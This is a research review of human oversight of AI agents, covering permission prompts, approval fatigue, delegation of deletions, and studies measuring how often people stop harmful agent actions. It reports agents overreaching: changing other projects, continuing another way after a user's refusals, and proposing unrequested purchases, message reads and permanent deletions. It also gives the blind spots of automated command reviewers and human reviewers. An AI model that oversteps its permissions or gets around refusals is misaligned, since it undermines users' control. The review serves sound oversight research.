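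Limits set beforehand can be too loose. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. After another practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

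The practitioners often attributed their approvals to inattention or haste, so a long run of approvals may not mean that the user no longer wants to be asked. A third of them (33.6 percent) said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

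Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not, by itself, be taken to mean that a user wants automatic approval in future. Sometimes the user may want it, since two interviewees said they had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents. But the record of clicks looks the same whether the user trusts the agent or is just tired.

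### Letting an assistant apply permissions automatically

One way to reduce prompts is to have people state a preference once and let software apply it from then on. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They gave 203 US adults short hypothetical cases and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant.

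Each participant answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with outside tools, such as a travel booking service. They chose from four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. "Always" and "never" gave the assistant a rule to apply automatically. In 5 of the 20 questions, the assistant mistakenly asked for data the task did not need.

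These mistakes made people more cautious. When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 82.8 percent of participants chose "always share" at least once and 68 percent chose "never share" at least once. When it also asked for unnecessary data, the figures were 74.4 and 78.8 percent. Part of the fall in "always share" may come from the design, since people had 5 questions in which to choose it rather than 15. Having fewer questions can't explain the rise in "never share".

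Many participants still agreed to share unnecessary data. They did so about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed the data was needed, and about 38 percent of the time even when they recognized that it wasn't. An assistant that learned from these answers would also learn some of the errors.

People's answers also depended heavily on the subject. They chose "always share" for 55.6 percent of requests about entertainment but only 22.2 percent of those about finance. They often withheld passport details and social security numbers, even when the task required them.

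### Irreversible actions and actions others can see

The students, the practitioners and the participants in the data survey were all more guarded about actions that are hard to reverse or that reach other people. The evidence for each property is uneven, though. The students' email had both, whereas deleting a file on one's own computer is often hard to reverse but doesn't reach other people. The practitioners' reluctance to allow such deletions is therefore the better evidence that irreversibility matters by itself. Some practitioners also ruled out access to live systems, where a mistake could affect other people.

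Sharing a passport number exposes it to an outside party and is practically impossible to undo. But Wu and colleagues did not test reversibility, and people may have withheld the number simply because it was sensitive. Their results are consistent with the pattern but are only weak evidence for it.

Permanently deleting files that colleagues still use has both properties, and all three groups' answers suggest that an agent should ask first. There is less evidence about deleting the user's own abandoned drafts, because neither the students nor the participants in the data survey considered deletions of any kind. That case depends almost entirely on what the practitioners said.

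### Preferences without the cost of interruption

The students who asked for a confirmation step had sent only one email each, and nobody asked whether they would still want the prompt at the fiftieth. The data survey had the same weakness. For data that people correctly considered necessary, they chose "share but ask next time" more often than "always share" (47.1 against 41.8 percent), but they didn't experience the repeated interruptions that this choice would cause with a real assistant.

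Practitioners do have to answer these prompts, and they are divided. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 percent refused blanket permissions and preferred to answer each request. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". A better question would offer a trade, such as ten more prompts a day in return for one fewer wrong deletion a year, but none of these studies included such a question.

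The samples also limit how far the results apply. The difference in the students' wish for approval is too large to attribute to chance, but 20 computer science students at one university are a poor guide to what an accountant or a retired teacher would want. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be more cautious, which is plausible but untested. The researchers recruited the practitioners, who were volunteers, through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

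People don't always describe their own habits accurately. In the practitioner survey, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of prompts. Ratings and interviews can't show whether people delegate fewer deletions when the risk is higher, or whether they would notice a wrong file in a list.

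People may also approve specific requests that go against their stated preferences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds what an assistant should do in hypothetical cases, then had them supervise a simulated one. In the group that set standing rules, 29 of 35 people chose "ask me first" for deletions. The assistant later asked people in this group to approve 56 actions they had not requested, each of a kind that the same person had earlier said it should never take. They approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but the study did not record why they changed their minds.

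## Experiments on whether people delegate less when an action is riskier

People say they want an agent to ask before it deletes something. If they act on that preference, they should delegate fewer deletions than searches when they can choose. The experiment closest to testing this found no such pattern, although it could easily have missed one. Other experiments raised the stakes of a decision directly and had mixed results on whether people then rely on a machine less.

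### Sixteen tasks with an optional assistant

Dizon and colleagues built a small content management system, a program for running a website, and had 73 undergraduates use it. The students could manage posts, roles and user accounts themselves through pages and forms, or type a request to a chat assistant that could make the same changes. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. After each successful change by the assistant, the application opened the page with the result so the student could check it.

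One group of 23 students had only the pages and forms. A second group of 25 also had the assistant and could use either. Dizon and colleagues told the remaining 25 to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but these students could still use the pages and forms if they needed to. Everyone did the same 16 tasks in the same order, each of which involved reading, creating, updating or deleting a record. Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for updating and deleting, which can destroy data, than for reading and creating.

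| Operation | Number of tasks | Example | Average chat turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 6 | Count users by nationality | 0.391 |
| Delete | 3 | Find and delete a user | 0.386 |
| Create | 4 | Create a new role | 0.354 |
| Update | 3 | Edit an existing post | 0.250 |

These averages come from the 50 students who had the assistant. They used it about as much for deletions as for reading, and about one and a half times as much for deletions as for updates. The differences between operations were not statistically significant (p = .086). If the type of operation had no effect, differences this large would occur about 9 times in 100, and the usual standard is fewer than 5. With only 50 people and three deletion tasks, a modest reluctance to delegate deletions could have gone undetected, but the averages show no sign of one.

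Differences between students were much larger. Dizon and colleagues measured them with an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in a measure that lies between people rather than within one person's results. An ICC of 0 would mean that students had no consistent tendency to use the chat more or less than others, and an ICC of 1 would mean that each student used it equally on every task. The ICC was .50, so about half the variation lay between students, and it stayed at .50 after accounting for each student's group. Even among those told to rely on the assistant, some hardly used it. The other half of the variation includes chance differences from one task to the next as well as any effects of the tasks themselves.

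The assistant saved effort but no measurable time. Students told to rely on it averaged 5.7 clicks and 46.6 seconds per task, compared with 10 clicks and 48.2 seconds for those without it. The saved effort may help explain why students delegated deletions. Two of the three deletion tasks began with finding the right record, and one message to the assistant could replace both the search and the deletion. Any caution about deleting would have had to outweigh that convenience.

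### What a count of chat turns can miss

Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive, mainly because a count of chat turns doesn't show how carefully students used the assistant. Typing "delete Maria's account" adds one turn, while first asking the assistant to show the account and then confirming the deletion adds two. Caution could therefore raise the count for deletions. The averages also don't measure the share of tasks that students delegated.

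The fixed order also means that the effects of practice and fatigue can't be separated from the effect of task type. The first of the 16 tasks was an update, which students did before they had any experience with the application. That alone might have lowered the average for updates.

The records also belonged to an application built for the experiment, not to the students, so a student who deleted the wrong user lost nothing that mattered outside the experiment. The students therefore had little reason to fear deletion, even though it was the riskiest operation in principle.

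Despite these doubts, Dizon and colleagues recommend that confirmation steps, previews and ways to reverse a change be at least as strong when an agent acts as when the user clicks a button. If a file manager asks for confirmation before a user deletes 200 files, an agent working in the same folder should not be able to skip that step. The recommendation holds even without proof that people ignore risk, because it requires only that designers can't count on users to keep risky tasks from the agent, and nothing in the data suggests that they can.

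### Delegating on a belief about accuracy

Someone may also delegate a deletion because they think the agent is unlikely to get it wrong. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked such beliefs across 7,200 decisions in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their study, 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order, with ten questions in each. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 percent of the time for spotting grammar errors, 60 percent for planning a day's travel and 90 percent for answering questions about pictures.

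For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI would get the next question right. They also rated their confidence in their own ability. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a statistical model that included both factors, a 10-point increase in the AI's perceived accuracy was associated with about 21 percent higher odds of delegating, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence with about 14 percent lower odds.

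Their beliefs changed slowly, however. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' estimates moved, on average, only about 52 percent of the distance required by Bayes' rule, which gives the correct revision of a belief after new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60 percent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. One wrong answer should lower the estimate to 54 percent (60 × 9 ÷ 10), but moving 52 percent of that distance would lower it only to about 57. To work out how firmly each person held their beliefs, Biswas and colleagues asked at the start of each task how one right or wrong answer would change the person's estimate.

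Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy at grammar was no guide to its accuracy with pictures. A user who has watched an agent find files faultlessly may similarly trust it somewhat more than they should to judge which files to delete. Lee and See advise trusting each function separately, but people don't do this by default.

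The participants learned immediately whether the AI was right, which people who delegate deletions usually don't. A wrong deletion looks like a success until someone misses the file, so beliefs that already change too slowly would also be changing in response to bad evidence.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows that people respond to the perceived chance of an error. It does not show whether they also respond to the size of the loss, because the researchers did not vary it.

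### Raising the stakes

Other researchers have varied the stakes directly, mostly in decisions about whose advice or services to use. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and choose either an algorithm or human experts to provide a service. The algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the experts 60 percent, and the student earned 4 euros for a success. Choosing the experts therefore cost the student 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

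For three services where failure could be grave (driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files), 50.7 percent of the students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8 percent for three with milder consequences (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The difference was significant (p = .014). Filiz and colleagues had expected grave consequences to make people think harder and choose the better option more often. They found the opposite, and describe a "tragedy of algorithm aversion" in which people reject the better algorithm most often where errors do the most harm.

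The services differed in more than their gravity, as Filiz and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, computers have forecast the weather for longer than they have driven cars, and students may not have believed the success rates were the same.

A later experiment largely removed this problem by changing only the description of what was at stake. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) gave 150 students the same business decision. When failure would barely affect the company's profits, 17.3 percent preferred a human consultant to a more successful computer program, compared with 30.7 percent when failure could ruin the company. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056).

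The gap was wider among the 99 business students, and clearly significant. Of these students, 11.5 percent chose the consultant when little was at stake, and 36.2 percent did when the company could fail. The other 51 students showed the reverse pattern, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 when the company could fail. This group is too small to show a real reversal, but its choices make the result among business students less persuasive as a finding about people in general.

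In both experiments, the grave consequences were imaginary and would have fallen on somebody else, while the student's own pay stayed the same. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, instead used small amounts of real money. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six difficult questions about visual details in films. Some participants could request advice from an AI without knowing that it was almost always wrong. In the versions with stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

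People relied slightly less on the AI when money was at stake. The average number of requests for advice fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another that reminded people of the stakes before every question. Participants could avoid any loss by declining to answer, but those with access to advice rarely did. With money at stake, they declined 2 percent of questions in the first experiment and 8 percent in the second, compared with 21 and 41 percent among people who had no AI to ask.

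Higher stakes can also have the opposite effect. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures. In the low-stakes group, people read that the disease was mild and that their bonus of £1.50 would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. In the high-stakes group, they read that it was life-threatening and that a bonus of £4.50 would shrink below 90 percent. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

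The high-stakes group spent longer on each picture when they had the AI's advice, but they were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. When participants had been right alone and the AI then gave a wrong answer, the typical participant kept the right answer 33 percent of the time in the high-stakes group and 42 percent in the low-stakes group. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = .054). Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The stakes themselves may not have caused this, because the two groups rated the task as equally important. The demand for 90 percent accuracy may also have made people doubt themselves.

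One experiment on language-model agents, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), compared riskier tasks with safer ones. Many users trusted the agent's plans for the riskier tasks even though those plans were flawed. The plans for the safer tasks were all sound, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of bad planning.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the students in the content management system had nothing to lose. Filiz and colleagues described grave consequences, and Marcoccia and colleagues took money away, whereas Dizon and colleagues relied on the word "delete" to convey the risk. The loss doesn't have to be real, since a description was enough to shift choices in the business experiments. But people who delete test data without hesitation may still be careful with their own files. The programmer who began deleting files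 by hand after an agent asked to erase a whole drive had something to lose, unlike the students. An experiment could test this explanation by having people clear out copies of their own folders, with a recycle bin for half of the participants and permanent deletion for the rest.

Whether people delegate also depends on the alternative. In the business experiments, a student who rejected the algorithm could turn to a human expert. Johnson's participants had only their own uncertain judgement, and they relied more on the AI when the stakes were higher. This fits the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people delegate more when they are less confident in themselves. The worry for shared folders is that a user who doesn't know which files matter may defer to the agent most readily when a mistake would be serious.

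Dizon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some people have a stable disposition to trust machines across tasks. They offer this only as a hypothesis because they didn't measure trust. Biswas and colleagues measured it before participants had seen the AI do anything. Each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 8.43 points higher. General trust in automation also predicted how often people delegated.

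Evidence on whether such habits last is mixed. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research at a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries or let an algorithm choose for them. They mostly kept to their initial decision about whether to delegate. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from a German research centre, describes games in which people were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money, and concludes that delegation is "not simply a stable preference". The two findings are compatible if people start with a tendency to delegate or not and revise it when the results give them a reason to.

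People can have a strong general tendency to delegate or not and still respond to risk. Suppose one person delegates 80 percent of searches and 60 percent of deletions, while another delegates 20 percent of searches and 10 percent of deletions. They differ widely in how much they delegate, but both delegate deletions less often than searches. An ICC of .50 is therefore no evidence that people treat a deletion like any other task. It could also reflect differences in typing speed, familiarity with chatbots or dislike of them.

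People may also respond to risk by delegating just as often but checking more. A virtual-reality experiment with 65 people found this. Participants had to work out which coating would protect a ramp from the atmosphere, then walk along the ramp to restart a machine. If they chose wrongly, the ramp could break and they would fall. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some trials and 70 metres in others.

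About half of the participants had an automated aid that gave a complete diagnosis, which they could accept at once or check against the instruments. When the ramp was at 70 metres, they checked more of the instruments and took longer to decide than when it was near the ground, although they said they trusted the aid just as much. Their checking declined over the session, but much less when the ramp was high than when it was low. Counting how often they used the aid would not have revealed these differences.

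Even at 70 metres, they checked less than the other participants, whose aid narrowed down the possible diagnoses but left the final one to them. The aid was also always right, so the extra checks could not have revealed any mistakes.

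## Experiments on whether people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it

Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how often people stop a harmful action when an agent asks for their approval. In one, paid testers stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. In the other, people without software backgrounds were asked to approve every action, and they stopped 59.6 percent of those that went beyond what they had requested.

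### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

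The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer, a second model that checks each action in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

Blocking a command whenever either the testers or the automated reviewer objected would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), barely more than the 937 that the reviewer blocked alone. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed, and both blocked the other 137.

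The testers were also least useful where the automated reviewer failed. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2 percent (6 of 116) of those it missed. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands the reviewer missed also looked acceptable to people.

The 89.6 percent figure applies when either reviewer can veto a command. Some systems instead pass the automated reviewer's objections to a person, who has the final say. If the testers had responded to those objections as they did to the commands in the experiment, they would have let 800 of the 937 blocked commands go ahead. They might have paid more attention if they had seen only the suspicious commands, but the experiment did not test that.

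Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The article doesn't list the commands that counted as clearly dangerous. If they were mostly the destructive, irreversible kind that the automated reviewer is designed to block, the comparison favoured it. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands either side refused, and refusing every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

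Simon Willison, a developer with no stake in the product, found the result about people believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that the automated reviewer still missed 11 percent of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

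### Attention over a long session

People often ignored computer warnings well before AI agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarize some of the earlier research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought when it looks like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions screen when installing an app. In a 2013 field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect known as habituation. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that most research on permission prompts has studied people outside software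 development.

Anthropic's experiment measured a similar decline in people supervising an agent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The article doesn't mention whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the drop may reflect differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

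Fatigue during the session also can't explain why the testers missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", which Salerno and colleagues also suggest as a reason for repeated approvals.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe, because someone who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve the next one too. We can use the testers' results to estimate when this would happen. Suppose people stop 5 percent of bad actions when the harness asks about everything, and 17 percent of the bad actions they are asked about when it asks rarely. Asking rarely would then stop more bad actions in total, even if the harness failed to ask about up to 70 percent of them.

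The drop in attention also lowers the value of each prompt. In the earlier example of a permanent deletion with a 1 percent chance of losing 5,000 dollars, a reviewer who stops 17 percent of errors saves 8.50 dollars on average. If the reviewer stops only 5 percent, the average saving falls to 2.50 dollars, just one dollar more than the review costs.

Attention may fade over months as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Unlike an approval prompt, a code review happens after the agent has written the change, and the reviewer decides whether the project should accept it. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the share that approved the code rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01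 to 0.79 per review.

In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The agents' submissions also stayed about the same size, so smaller changes do not explain why reviewers approved more of them.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out that the code improved. Their results are consistent with approval fatigue, but they are weaker evidence for it than an experiment in which the researchers know which action is bad.

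### Eighteen actions in plain language

In Yan's experiment, 113 people each supervised a simulated assistant through one day as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. They knew that their job was to decide what the assistant could do. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

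One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated triage, in which a model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which the person should see. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

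| | Approve every action | Automated triage | Rules written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6 percent | 53.9 percent | 39.6 percent |
| Approved deleting the timesheet when asked | 35 percent (12 of 34) | 36 percent (16 of 44) | 59 percent (17 of 29) |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

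After statistical adjustment, the written rules stopped a smaller share of overreach than asking people to approve every action, by 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than automated triage, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. People asked to approve every action wrongly blocked 5.9 percent of the necessary actions.

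The automated triage sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. A model can therefore flag every questionable action and still provide limited protection if a person makes the final decision. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including an airport ride. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stop more overreach. That is weak evidence against approval fatigue, since 18 prompts in one short session may be too few to tire anyone.

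People can notice overreach and approve it anyway. Thirty of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which they may have found helpful. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68 percent of the overreach. The timesheet deletion is a clearer test, because the prompt described it as permanent and none of the assigned tasks required it. About a third of the people in the first two groups still approved it.

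In the group with written rules, only the 29 people whose rule for deletions was "ask me first" saw the timesheet prompt. The published totals imply that five of the other six had allowed deletions automatically and one had forbidden them. In total, the assistant deleted the timesheet for 22 of the 35 people in that group, or 63 percent.

### Why most of the rules said "ask"

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81 percent. These rules only postponed the decision until the action came up, when the person would have to make it.

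One reason is that the categories were broad. A single rule for deletions covered moving a promotional email to the trash, removing a duplicate itinerary and permanently deleting the timesheet. "Do it automatically" would have allowed all three, and "never" would have blocked the two that were necessary. Participants answered two example questions for each category before writing their rules. They gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. They answered "ask" to both in another 52 cases, and 51 of those became "ask" rules.

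Broad categories can't fully explain why people chose "ask". None of the assigned tasks required the assistant to read private information, so choosing "never" for that category would have caused no inconvenience, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what the assistant would propose later, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible. Yan also suggests that "ask" can look like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never".

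It is less clear why these people approved 67 percent of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked about every action. Some of the difference could arise because "never" rules had already blocked the actions people objected to most. That can't explain why the group stopped less overreach overall, since the overall figure includes everything those rules blocked. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Participants felt similarly in control in all three groups.

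Yan ran the study alone, without an employer or sponsor, and registered the main analyses in advance. Yan had also built a working system for applying such rules, so the result went against Yan's own design. But one person decided which actions counted as overreach, and a different choice could have changed the percentages. Yan also recruited extra people for the written-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among participants recruited earlier, the rules did even worse, stopping 25 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, though only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

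### Why one group caught so much more

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
|---|---|---|
| What they had to judge | A shell command | A description in plain language |
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Main job | A coding task | Deciding on the assistant's actions |
| Whose work it was | Part of a test environment | Their own, in an imagined day |
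| Share of bad actions stopped | 13.6 percent | 59.6 percent |

The wording of the prompts probably accounts for some of the difference. Anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, is harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts tend to show the command rather than its effect on files. Even a short, familiar-looking command can run a script that does something else. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) contrasts such commands with requests to edit a file, which show the changes themselves. However, the commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous as written, and the testers were professionals. Many of them probably didn't read the command closely, in which case plainer wording would have helped only if it caught their attention.

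Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. The volunteers were split into groups of 20 that saw different amounts of information. Those who saw only a short description stopped 45 percent of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps raised it to about 68 percent. With more to read, the median decision time rose from 16 to 39 seconds. Volunteers also wrongly blocked more of the legitimate requests, about 13 percent compared with about 8 percent.

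People also check more carefully when they expect to find a problem. About two in five of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation would become the main danger if harmful requests were rare, as they usually are in practice. An agent that picks the wrong files one time in a hundred is much closer in this respect to Anthropic's experiment.

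Fatigue from repeated prompts does not explain most of the difference between the two studies. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 59.6 percent in Yan's study. Fatigue may have lowered the testers' rate further as the sessions went on.

Nobody in either experiment could lose anything of their own. Yan asked people to imagine that the inbox, the trip and the bank account were theirs, and gave them no task except supervising. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish in an environment someone else had set up, and some may have reasonably assumed that a destructive command could do no real harm there. The same people might be more careful with their own files, so 13.6 percent could be too low for ordinary work. But people also face deadlines in their own work and may see many more prompts over months of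 use, which could make them less careful.

These differences matter when choosing a detection rate for the shared folder. If the agent proposes a deletion twice a year and the prompt lists the files in plain words, the user's chance of catching a mistake may be closer to the rate in Yan's study. If the deletion is one of many commands the user approves in an afternoon, Anthropic's result is the better estimate.

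### Looking without finding the fault

The people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt. More time and a stronger warning can help, but people may still miss a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6 percent of participants spotted a problem when they had just a notice at the start, compared with 20 percent when a reminder appeared beside every reply and 25 percent when an alert interrupted the work if the agent's output was suspicious. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

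The comparison between the warnings is uncertain because Li and colleagues give two conflicting sets of group sizes. But even with the most intrusive alert, three-quarters of participants did not report anything wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, studied what people do when they have several minutes to check an agent's work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, they first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some kept giving instructions and approving steps but paid attention only to whether the final result seemed to work. One began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

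The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that they were responsible for the finished code.

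Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has checked properly.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in ways that could not reveal the fault. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they didn't realize what it meant.

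The same thing can happen with a list of files to delete. A user who opens the first five and confirms that they are old learns little about whether the list includes a file that the auditors need. Sorting the list by owner or searching it for contracts would be a better test of whether the agent misunderstood what "old" meant.

Participants improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28 percent of the silent faults in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second. They checked about as often as before, but seem to have chosen better checks and interpreted the results more accurately. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though both groups were small. People who fixed a fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't, but some of that time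 went into making the repair.

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so the overall rate depends on which ones they chose. Participants fixed one silent fault 75 percent of the time and another only 8 percent. The programs were short exercises, and one participant said they seemed too unimportant to justify much effort. Most tasks contained a fault, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be with a reliable agent.

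Planted errors can also measure oversight in everyday work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends occasionally putting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. An organization could add a file that obviously should be kept to a proposed deletion list, provided the harness would never delete it. This would measure how often its own staff catch mistakes involving its own files, though employees who knew about the tests might check more carefully than usual.

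An obvious failure made participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds more widely, a user who has just restored a wrongly deleted file will read the agent's next list carefully, but may skim again after one list without errors.

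## What usage records show about approval in practice

Usage records cover people working on their own projects, where they can lose something by approving the wrong action. The records show how often people approve actions, but few identify which approved actions were wrong, so most of them can't be used to measure how often people should have refused.

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. The August 2026 article that reported the experiment with 1,053 testers also gives these, several of which count different things:

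| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Prompts for single actions that users approved | 97 percent |
| Plans that users rejected | 39 percent |
| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5 percent |
| Users who had ever switched prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62 percent |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts switched off | 25 percent |

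### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97 percent suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It reported a rate of 93 percent in an earlier article, so refusals fell from 7 percent of prompts to 3 percent. Anthropic doesn't say in either article which users or months it counted. Refusals may have fallen because users became less careful, because the two articles covered different users, or because the agent improved.

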